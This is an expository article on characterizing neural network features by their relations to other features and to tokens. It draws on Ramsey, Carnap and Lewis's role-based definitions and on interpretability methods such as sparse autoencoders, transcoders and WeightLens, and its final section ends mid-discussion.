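# Characterizing a neural network feature by its relations to other features

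## Features, dictionaries and the kinds of relation between features

A neural network feature is a direction or unit in the network that is active on only some inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have extracted millions of features from language models. Many have everyday names, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "bugs in code", but many others have no obvious name. A relational description instead describes such a feature by how it connects to other features and to the words the model reads and produces. Philosophers have long worked with the same idea. Inferential-role semantics holds that a term's meaning consists in the inferences into and out of it, and Frank Ramsey and David Lewis showed how to define a theory's unfamiliar terms by their roles in the theory.

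### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 130,000 items. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of the model reads from and adds to.

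A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from other token positions, and its feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each position on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update as a sum, where x is the state of the stream at layer ℓ:

xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + Attention(xˡ) + MLP(xˡ + Attention(xˡ))

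Each block only adds to the stream, so the final state is a sum, and a researcher can ask how much each earlier component contributed to it. After the last layer, a second table, the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

### Why researchers moved away from single neurons

A neuron, the obvious unit to study, is one element of an MLP block, with one set of weights for its input and another for its output. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the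 messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in activation space. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts rarely interfere with each other as long as only a few are present at once.

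Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a model in which very few neurons fire at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common and each calls for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Mixing therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing here is in superposition.

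Some researchers now dispute the case against neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons can also be described by their relations, but most work on relations uses features from a second, specially trained network.

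### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The commonest such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It has an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024, the encoder computes the activation of feature i from the residual stream vector x as

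fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The dot product eᵢ · x is large when x points the way eᵢ points. So the feature is active when the stream has enough of that direction in it, and otherwise its activation is exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the decoder vectors dᵢ of the active features, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant:

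x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activation. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the network could just copy its input through, because the hidden layer is far wider than the input. The penalty favors giving a separate feature to each pattern that recurs across many inputs.

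A dictionary is the full set of features from one trained SAE. Each feature belongs to a particular dictionary, and a different training run gives a different set. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature captured. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

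*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats an SAE feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder and a decoder, whereas researchers often identify a feature with its decoder vector alone. The encoder vector is the direction the feature reads from, and it determines when the feature is active. The decoder vector is the direction the feature writes to, and it determines what the feature adds to the residual stream when active. Relations between features depend on both vectors, because one feature influences a later one when the direction it writes to overlaps with the direction the later one reads from.

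An SAE rebuilds the same vector it reads, so it describes a state of the model and skips the step that produced it. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, usually for an MLP block, and its features can stand in for that block's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With aˡ for the vector of feature activations at layer ℓ, the two equations are

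aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡ a¹ + D²→ˡ a² + … + Dˡ→ˡ aˡ

JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold, Eˡ holds the encoder vectors of layer ℓ, each D holds the decoder vectors from one layer to another, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. If the researcher holds the attention pattern and the normalization factors fixed, the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, so the researcher can calculate how much each one contributes. These numbers describe the replacement model, which can behave differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

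### How features ordinarily get their names

Features in either kind of network come without names. To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the snippets on which the feature is most active (its top activating examples) and look for what they share. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labeled "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is labeled "typos". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives these examples and reports that dictionaries commonly hold 16,384 to 262,144 features, while studies that check features by hand typically cover about a hundred. Language models therefore write the labels and also score them, with no correct labels to compare against.

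The resulting labels can be wrong. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a feature at layer 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that fires on 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell", and whose automatic label misses what the feature does. Choosing the strongest examples can also make a label too narrow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the top activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature are nearly all references to the bridge, but its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects that most of the feature's activations are these weaker ones, so the name fits only the strongest.

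Even a perfect label would leave a further problem. Top examples show when a feature is active, but Liu and Deng stress that this is a correlation, which leaves open what would change in the model's computation if the feature were inactive. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give the example of a feature that makes a model go back over its reasoning when researchers turn it up. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might equally just make the word "Wait" more likely.

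Abstract features in the middle layers are the hardest to label. In the experience of Ameisen and colleagues, many features in early layers respond to a particular word and many in late layers promote a particular word, and both kinds are easy to label. To label the features in between, the researchers looked at which other features they were connected to, as well as the usual examples.

Several measurements fit this. Lin and colleagues computed how widely the influences on a feature's activation spread over the preceding tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with 26 layers, the spread grew with depth and levelled off around layers 13 to 16. A labeler can find the word in every snippet when a feature depends on one word, but has nothing so visible to find when it depends on a whole passage. Liu and Deng found that the share of features tied to a tight cluster of output tokens was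 high in the first layers of two Gemma-2 models, lower through the middle and high again at the end. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose with depth. A feature may also be useful for reconstruction while lying far from every token's embedding, in which case, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *VASAE*, the vocabulary contains no name for it. These measurements of how features relate to words and context help explain the labelers' difficulty, but they are weaker evidence of its size because they don't count bad labels.

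### Relations that can stand in for a name

If connected features help a person label a feature, they may also help characterize the feature when no label can be found. The most direct relation is the causal effect of one feature on another on a single input. In a transcoder, this effect is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second, and an attribution graph maps these effects for one prompt. The part of the connection that runs directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt. Its strength, called the virtual weight, is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector (in a cross-layer transcoder, the first feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between are summed first).

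Virtual weights can be computed without any text, but millions of features share one stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues found that the weight can be large even between features that are never active together. Such a weight has no effect in practice, and they call it interference. Finding it requires data on co-activation, meaning which features are active on the same token or passage. But co-activation doesn't establish that either feature influences the other, because both may simply be responding to the same text.

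Other relations concern how finely a dictionary divides concepts. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. A "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature one. Within a single dictionary, one feature may be broader than another and so should be active whenever the narrower one is, but often it isn't. In feature absorption, the broad feature fails to fire on cases where the narrower one fires instead, which leaves the broad feature with arbitrary exceptions. Kim and colleagues also describe a case in which two features divide a concept arbitrarily, though each looks good when examined alone. These relations partly reflect how the dictionary was trained, so a description that relies on them also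 reflects accidents of that training.

| Relation | What is measured | Needs data? | Causal or statistical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on one input | How much one active feature adds to another's input on a given prompt | Yes, one prompt | Causal in the transcoder's stand-in model; an intervention must confirm it in the original |
| Fixed weight connection | Overlap between one feature's writing direction and another's reading direction | No | A possible causal route, which may never be used |
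| Co-activation | How often, or how strongly, two features are active together | Yes, a large sample of text | Statistical |
| Splitting | Which features of a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller one | Two dictionaries, and usually text to compare firings | Statistical or geometric |
| Broader and narrower | Whether one feature's firings include another's | Yes, a large sample of text | Statistical |
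| Similarity of direction | The angle between two decoder vectors | No | Neither; it is geometric |

### Similarity of direction

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors u and v by their lengths, ‖u‖ and ‖v‖, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A high cosine between two decoder vectors means that the two features add nearly the same direction to the residual stream.

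The best-known comparison of feature directions is the set of feature neighborhoods in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton and colleagues took a feature they could already name and listed the features with the closest directions. Close to "Golden Gate Bridge" were features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Next came features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further out were features for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye. The pattern also held for more abstract subjects. Anthropic's summary of the work lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" near a feature for inner conflict.

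These are a few chosen neighborhoods, and features can be close for different reasons. Kim and colleagues treat a high cosine as a sign of possible splitting. Lin and colleagues examined six features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and the ten nearest neighbors of each, and found that neighbors tend to depend on a similar breadth of context. So two features may be close because they share a subject, are fragments of one concept, or are similarly abstract. The cosine is the same in both directions, so by itself it cannot distinguish a cause from its effect or a broad feature from a narrow one.

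A more basic limit is that describing features through other features may never lead to one the reader already understands. The neighborhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is informative because the reader already knows what Alcatraz and Yosemite are. For an abstract feature in a middle layer, the neighbors, the features that drive it and the features it drives may all be as nameless as the feature itself.

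## Writing a feature's description as a definition by role

The same difficulty arises with scientific terms such as "force". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), every method of measuring a force relies on some law of classical mechanics, so people learn what "force" means from laws that themselves contain the word. Two unfamiliar terms can also be defined by each other. Lewis's *Naming the Colours* (1997) gives the example of defining red as the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red as the inner state that red things typically cause. Both statements are true, but they are almost no help to someone who understands neither term. Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and Lewis developed a way to avoid this circularity by introducing all the unfamiliar terms together, through their relations to one another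 and to terms that people already understand.

### Ramsey's unnamed things

Ramsey's *Theories* (1929) separates the facts a theory explains, which he called the primary system, from the theory's own terms, the secondary system. The theory's axioms contain only secondary terms, and its "dictionary" defines each primary term using secondary ones.

His example is a person whose experiences are seeing blue or red, feeling their eyes open or shut, and stepping forward or back. The theory that explains these experiences has three places arranged in a loop, and the person is always at exactly one of them. Place 1 is always blue, place 2 alternates between blue and red, and place 3 follows no known law. In the dictionary, "I see blue now" becomes "the place where I am is blue now, and my eyes are open". From the axioms and the dictionary, one can derive laws that mention only experiences, such as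 that the person never feels their eyes open twice without feeling them shut in between.

Ramsey then asked whether one could define the secondary terms, such as "place 2 is blue", from experiences alone. He found that one could, at least in a finite case, but that the definitions would be complicated and partly arbitrary. One can't just invert the dictionary, because experience has only three varying quantities and the theory has five. No experience determines the color of place 3 when nobody is looking at it, so a definition would have to stipulate it, for example as red unless someone sees that it is blue. If the person later discovered the law for place 3, they would have to change the definition, and with it the meaning of the whole theory. Descriptions of features also need to allow additions without such redefinition, since researchers keep measuring new connections.

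Ramsey's solution was to do without such definitions. He replaced the secondary terms with variables and put "there are" in front:

(∃α, β, γ): dictionary · axioms

In words, there are some α, β and γ for which the dictionary and the axioms all hold. Ramsey compared this sentence to a story that begins "Once upon a time". A later sentence about a king in the story has no complete meaning outside it, but a reader can reason about the king as well as about a real person, provided they don't mix up two stories. Any later addition to the theory must therefore go inside the same "there are". Likewise, "There is a feature that the token '(' raises" and "there is a feature that makes ')' more likely" could both be true because of two different features. To record that a single feature fits both descriptions, a researcher has to put both findings under one "there is".

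### Carnap's split between fact and meaning

Philosophers now call Ramsey's formula the Ramsey sentence of a theory. Carnap used it to separate what a theory claims about the world from what it contributes to the meaning of its terms. Write T(t) for a theory with its new terms t, and T(X) for the same theory with variables in their place:

Ramsey sentence: ∃X T(X)

Carnap sentence: ∃X T(X) → T(t)

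The Ramsey sentence has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the full theory, so it makes the same predictions. The Carnap sentence is a rule for using the new terms: if some things fit the theory, the new terms name things that fit it. This rule makes no predictions. Together the two sentences are equivalent to the original theory. Carnap therefore treated the Ramsey sentence as the theory's factual part and the Carnap sentence as true by virtue of meaning.

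A researcher can test the factual claim that a network contains features connected in a certain way, but the names x, y and z for those features are a choice of wording.

Carnap's rule leaves open which things the terms name when several sets of things fit. In 1961 he defined theoretical terms using an operator from the mathematician David Hilbert, which stands for some object that fits without specifying which. Lewis wanted each term to refer to a definite thing.

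### Lewis's definitions

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned the Ramsey sentence into a method of definition:

1. Divide the vocabulary into new terms, which the theory introduces, and old terms, which people understood beforehand. The old terms needn't describe observations. They can include mathematical terms and words such as "because".
2. Write the theory as one long sentence, called its postulate, in which every new term is a name.
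3. Replace each new name with a variable. Any list of things that makes the resulting formula true, with one thing for each variable, is a realizer of the theory.
4. Define each new name as the corresponding member of the theory's only realizer.

The definitions contain only old terms and variables, so they aren't circular.

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) illustrates the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before and learn what they mean only from the story. If they find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum. Lewis held that scientific identifications also follow by deduction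 once scientists know what fills a role.

Lewis required a theory to have exactly one realizer, whereas the Ramsey sentence requires only at least one. His reason was that people who introduce a name imply that there is exactly one thing for it to name. He accepted that a theory could have had several realizers, but saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope that a good theory in fact has just one.

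Not everyone thinks the hope is realistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerhard Schurz's objection that measurements usually cover too few objects to fix a quantity such as temperature everywhere. Schurz proposed counting only natural kinds as possible realizers, which would rule out artificial rivals. The mathematician Max Newman objected more generally that a purely structural description is too easy to satisfy. Uniqueness still has defenders, including David Balcarras, who argues for that part of Lewis's account in his 2026 article "Defining theoretical terms", listed on his PhilPeople page.

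### An invented example with brackets

Consider an invented network, far simpler than a real one, with three features that keep track of brackets. The theory of these features is:

- The input token "(" raises x.
- The input token ")" raises y.
- x switches z on.
- y switches z off.
- z raises the score of ")" as the next token.

The new terms are x, y and z. The old terms are the two tokens and the words for the relations, such as "raises" and "switches on". Write B(x, y, z) for all five claims together. Replacing the names with the variables u, v and w gives the Ramsey sentence:

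∃u ∃v ∃w B(u, v, w)

In English, this means there are three features such that "(" raises the first, ")" raises the second, the first switches the third on, the second switches the third off, and the third raises the score of ")". The Carnap sentence adds that if any three features fit this description, x, y and z do.

Lewis's method defines z as the third member of the only trio that fits:

z = the w for which there are u and v such that, for all u′, v′ and w′, B(u′, v′, w′) is true if and only if u′ = u, v′ = v and w′ = w

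The "if and only if" ensures that the trio u, v, w fits the definition and that no other trio does. The definition doesn't contain x, y, or a label such as "inside brackets", although a reader might well choose that label after seeing it.

### When the fit is imperfect

Suppose a researcher measures the following connections in a small dictionary, also invented. All other connections are zero, and a connection counts as present if its strength is at least 0.3 in either direction.

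| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Token "(" | Feature 12 | +0.9 |
| Token ")" | Feature 40 | +0.8 |
| Token "." | Feature 58 | +0.9 |
| Feature 12 | Feature 77 | +0.7 |
| Feature 12 | Feature 91 | +0.6 |
| Feature 40 | Feature 77 | −0.6 |
| Feature 40 | Feature 91 | −0.1 |
| Feature 58 | Feature 77 | −0.4 |
| Feature 77 | Score of ")" | +0.5 |
| Feature 91 | Score of ")" | +0.1 |

Features 12, 40 and 77 satisfy all five claims. Feature 58 can't replace 40, because ")" doesn't raise 58. Feature 91 can't replace 77, because 40 hardly lowers 91 and 91 hardly raises ")". So x is 12, y is 40 and z is 77.

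If feature 77 raised the score of ")" by only 0.2, no trio would satisfy all five claims. Lewis held that when a theory comes nowhere near to having a realizer, its terms name nothing. His example was "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But if something comes near enough to realizing the theory, and nearer than anything else does, the terms name that nearest realizer. For example, if the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, the story is false of everyone, but the listeners still know who Y is. Features 12, 40 and 77 would still satisfy four of the five claims, and no other trio would satisfy more than three, so z would still be 77.

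Lewis also suggested requiring only that most of the postulate's claims hold, but this can allow more than one realizer. In the bracket example, if four of the five claims were enough, the trio 12, 58 and 77 would also qualify under the original measurements, since it fails only the claim about the input token ")". The looser theory would then have two realizers, even though one fits better than the other. Ranking the candidates by how well they fit avoids this problem.

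When two realizers fit equally well, the names refer to nothing, according to the 1970 paper. In the 1972 paper, Lewis compared such a name to "the moon of Mars", which refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. He applied the rule even when the realizers overlap, as when the detective's story is true both of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, Peacock and Scarlet.

This rule is too strict for features. Suppose feature 12 splits in a larger dictionary into one feature for "(" in prose and another for "(" in code, and each switches feature 77 on. Two trios now fit the description, and they differ only in x. Under the rule, z refers to nothing, although feature 77 fills its role in both trios.

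In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis softened his position. He held that the names refer to nothing if the realizers are very different, and are indeterminate between them if the realizers are very similar. In intermediate cases, it is indeterminate which of these holds. He also described the philosopher Katherine Bedard's proposal that a statement with indeterminate names is true if it is true for every way of choosing between the realizers. Two trios that share two members are presumably similar enough for the names to be indeterminate rather than empty. It is then indeterminate which feature x is, but z is definitely feature 77. This position suits feature dictionaries better than his earlier one, because feature splitting is common in them.

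Sometimes the realizers are too many and too different for this to help. A theory that contains only the link between red and the experience of red is equally true of green and the experience of green, and of every other such pair. Lewis solved this by adding something that distinguishes the colors, such as the fact that red is the color of English pillar boxes (mailboxes). The bracket theory would have the same problem if it mentioned no tokens, since any feature that one input switches on and another switches off might fit it.

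Lewis used a logic in which an identity between two names is true whenever both names refer to nothing. Balcarras finds this implausible and recommends a weaker logic. If researchers comparing dictionaries followed Lewis's rule, they would count two descriptions that fit no feature as descriptions of the same feature. They should report a match only when each description has a realizer.

### Why a feature with an index still needs a role

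In physics, people may have no way to pick out a fundamental property except by its role. Schwarz's blog post *Lewis's argument for Humility* illustrates this with "schmass", an imaginary property that takes the place of mass in every law. If people know mass only as whatever plays the mass role, no observation could show them that the world contains mass rather than schmass. Schwarz thinks Lewis's own argument for such a conclusion contains several serious mistakes, but he finds this simpler one fairly convincing.

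A researcher doesn't need a role description to refer to a feature, because each feature already has an index in its dictionary. They can look up feature 77, read its encoder and decoder vectors, record when it is active, and steer it without knowing what it does.

The closest case in Lewis's 1970 paper is a machine whose states people know only through laws such as "in state A, this input puts the machine into state B and produces that output". Engineers later work out the mechanism and find that certain physical states, and no others, obey these laws. They can then deduce which physical state is state A. By contrast, a researcher with a transcoder already has the parts and the strengths of their connections, and has to work out the laws.

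We still need the description because the index doesn't specify what the feature does. We also need it to recognize the feature in another dictionary, where number 77 may do something unrelated and the bracket feature may be number 20,311 or missing. Lewis drew a similar contrast between a numeral, which names the same number whatever the solar system is like, and a phrase such as "the number of solar planets", which names whichever number fits. A role description likewise picks out whichever feature fits it in a given dictionary.

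Unusually, the relations in a network are also measured numbers, so whoever writes the description must decide how exact to make it. "Feature x raises z by exactly 0.7" would exclude nearly every other feature in the original dictionary but would probably match nothing in another. "Feature x raises z by at least 0.3" is more likely to match something in another dictionary, but also more likely to match several features. Lewis noted that, in general, a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers and more likely to have none.

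Later measurements may change the numbers in a feature's description or add new relations. Lewis was undecided about what happens to a term's meaning when scientists revise the theory that introduced it. They could define the term by the current version of the theory, so that its meaning shifts with every revision, or keep the original definition and let the term name whatever comes nearest to fitting it. This choice hardly matters within one dictionary, because the index fixes which feature the researcher is describing and a revision only corrects the description. In another dictionary, the revised description may match a different feature than the original did.

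There may also be no sharp line between the relations that define a term and those that just happen to hold, a problem that inferential-role semantics shares. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that this makes the meanings of theoretical terms imprecise, but argues that the imprecision normally doesn't matter because it seldom affects what a term refers to. This is more reassuring for a feature with a known index than for one that must be found in another dictionary, where the choice of relations determines what counts as a match.

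## Tying the description to tokens through embeddings and unembeddings

Lewis's method requires old terms that people understand before they learn the theory. For a language model, tokens can serve as these terms. The input and output are both lists of tokens, so anyone who runs the model can see which tokens went in and came out without interpreting any features. Two researchers who disagree about what a feature represents can still agree that the input contained "(".

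A token anchor is a link between a feature and particular input or output tokens. The bracket theory has three: "(" raises x, ")" raises y, and z raises the score of ")". These anchors rule out many other trios of features that would otherwise fit the description, and they let a chain of relations end at a token the reader already knows. They leave open whether tokens connect to anything outside the text.

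Although the tokens are visible, the links aren't. Researchers have to compute them from the model's weights or measure them by running the model.

### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

Write wₜ for token t's vector in the embedding matrix and uₜ for its vector in the unembedding matrix. A feature with encoder vector eᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ then has two scores for each token:

input score of t = wₜ · eᵢ

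output score of t = dᵢ · uₜ

A high input score means that reading t pushes the feature toward being active. A high output score means the feature, when active, directly raises the model's score for t. Each score is a virtual weight with a token in place of one of the two features. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the encoder vector gives the input scores for the whole vocabulary at once, and multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix gives the output scores. Liu and Deng also apply the model's final normalization to the decoder vector, because the model normalizes the residual stream before it scores tokens.

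The output projection grew out of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the unembedding matrix to the state h after any layer, not just the last:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

LayerNorm is the normalization step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) describe how these early predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final one as each layer added its update.

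Researchers then applied the same matrix to individual parts of a model. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes neurons that raise related tokens together, such as "press", "news" and "media", and an SAE feature that raises "Food" and "food".

Such lists are easy to overinterpret, because even a meaningless direction has some highest-scoring tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, instead examined the distribution of scores across all tokens. They compared neurons known to encode a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The single-concept neurons had more sharply peaked scores, with a few tokens far above the rest. The median single-concept neuron had more sharply peaked scores than 90% of the random neurons in one model and 95% in another.

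Reading off the top tokens failed for neurons that mix concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues took a Gemma-2 neuron's top tokens, masked them, took the next ones, and so on, but this did no better than chance at describing what activates the neuron. They did better by searching near the neuron's weight vector for directions with sharply peaked token scores. Descriptions of those directions scored 0.46 to 0.71 on the same kind of test, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for chance.

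### WeightLens, step by step

A usable method therefore has to separate real anchors from accidental high scores. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, designed one for transcoder features and called it WeightLens. They start at the first layer and repeat three steps for each feature:

1. Compute the feature's input and output scores for every token, and keep the outliers. The input outliers become candidates for the tokens that activate the feature.
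2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, and pick out the unusually strong ones. Add the tokens that already describe those earlier features to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token alone, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

They then merge different forms of the same word. The output outliers can form an optional second part of the description.

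To decide what counts as an outlier, they use the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a token's score exceeds the average for the vocabulary:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The cutoff for tokens is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B (a small Meta model), and 4 for GPT-2. Suppose a Gemma feature's input scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A token then needs a score of at least 0.02 + 4.5 × 0.15 = 0.695.

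| Token | Input score | z | Outlier at 4.5? | Activates the feature alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bracket" | 0.86 | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "Tuesday" | 0.80 | 5.2 | Yes | No |
| "brackets" | 0.74 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| "parenthesis" | 0.68 | 4.4 | No | Yes |
| "the" | 0.05 | 0.2 | No | No |

Step 1 yields "bracket", "Tuesday" and "brackets", and misses "parenthesis". Suppose an earlier feature already has "parenthesis" in its description, and its connection to this feature has a z-score above 3, the cutoff for connections. Step 2 then adds "parenthesis" to the candidates. Step 3 removes "Tuesday". Merging the two forms of "bracket" then leaves the description "bracket, parenthesis".

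Step 3 is necessary partly because vocabularies are large. If the scores of a meaningless direction followed a bell curve, about 3 tokens in 100,000 would have a z-score above 4, so one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass by chance. False candidates would also accumulate, since each layer inherits tokens from the layers before it.

Two Gemma-2-2B features show why inheritance helps. Both are active on the word "all", one at layer 18 and the other at layer 20. The layer-18 feature had high input scores for "All", "all" and "ALL". The layer-20 feature had its highest input scores for "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. But it had a very strong connection from the layer-18 feature, so it could inherit "all" from that feature.

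Golimblevskaia and colleagues checked this connection against an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the input of the layer-20 feature, almost as much as the 8.91 from the embedding of "all". So the token "all" did drive the layer-20 feature, even though it had not been identified through the input projection.

Testing each token in isolation can also miss relevant tokens. For example, a layer-3 feature is active on Python code that draws plots. An earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates it in isolation. The token "receptor" does activate it, and also appears often among its top examples. The resulting description is correct about "receptor" but omits the plotting code.

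### How many features have token anchors

Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained a validated description for 58.8% of the features in the smallest GPT-2 model, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These shares depend on the cutoffs and on the requirement that a single token work on its own, so they measure how many features pass this test.

In Gemma and Llama, the share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle layers and partly recovered later. GPT-2 had no dip. The researchers suspect the dip comes from rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order that Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't. The three models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

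Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest to describe from its weights. Only about six of its features are active on a typical token, but most of them respond to very specific contexts. By layer 21, many features work like a lookup from a word to the word that usually follows it, such as from "apologize" to "for" or "will" to "be". Such a feature can be tied to tokens at both its input and its output, which makes it especially easy to describe by its role.

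The researchers also compared WeightLens descriptions with labels that language models had written from top activating examples, using another language model as the judge. On about 250 features per layer, the WeightLens descriptions generally did better on clarity, which measures how easily a language model can use a description to write text that activates the feature. The same was true of how much more strongly features responded to text matching the description than to random text. But the labels from examples did better on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on text that fits its description. Many features evidently respond to contexts that a short list of tokens leaves out.

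When WeightLens found no valid tokens for a feature, the label from examples was also poor. Token anchors therefore mostly help describe features that were already fairly easy to describe, and the features that most need a relational description tend to lack token anchors.

WeightLens validates only the input tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the output tokens may be noisy and that they have no way to check them, so they make that part of the description optional.

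Liu and Deng checked whether SAE features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B affect their top output tokens. They selected features whose top ten output tokens formed a tight cluster, mostly variants of one word. On the prompt where each feature was most active, they set the feature to zero and measured the change in its top token's score. For comparison, they removed a feature whose top tokens formed no cluster, but which was active at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. Removing the selected feature changed its token's score more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

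Researchers can validate an output anchor if they have text that activates the feature. The experiment measures only the size of the change, and covers only features with a clear cluster of tokens, so it doesn't show how far to trust a looser list of tokens.

### Describing features by what they promote

A feature's input and output tokens can suggest quite different descriptions of it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is mainly active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

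One study compared three ways of gathering evidence for a feature's label. The usual way is to collect the text examples that activate the feature most strongly. The second is to project the feature onto the vocabulary and take the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The third is to fix the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 short random passages, and record which tokens' scores change most. In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a description.

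Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they generated one set of texts while steering the feature and one set for each of two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

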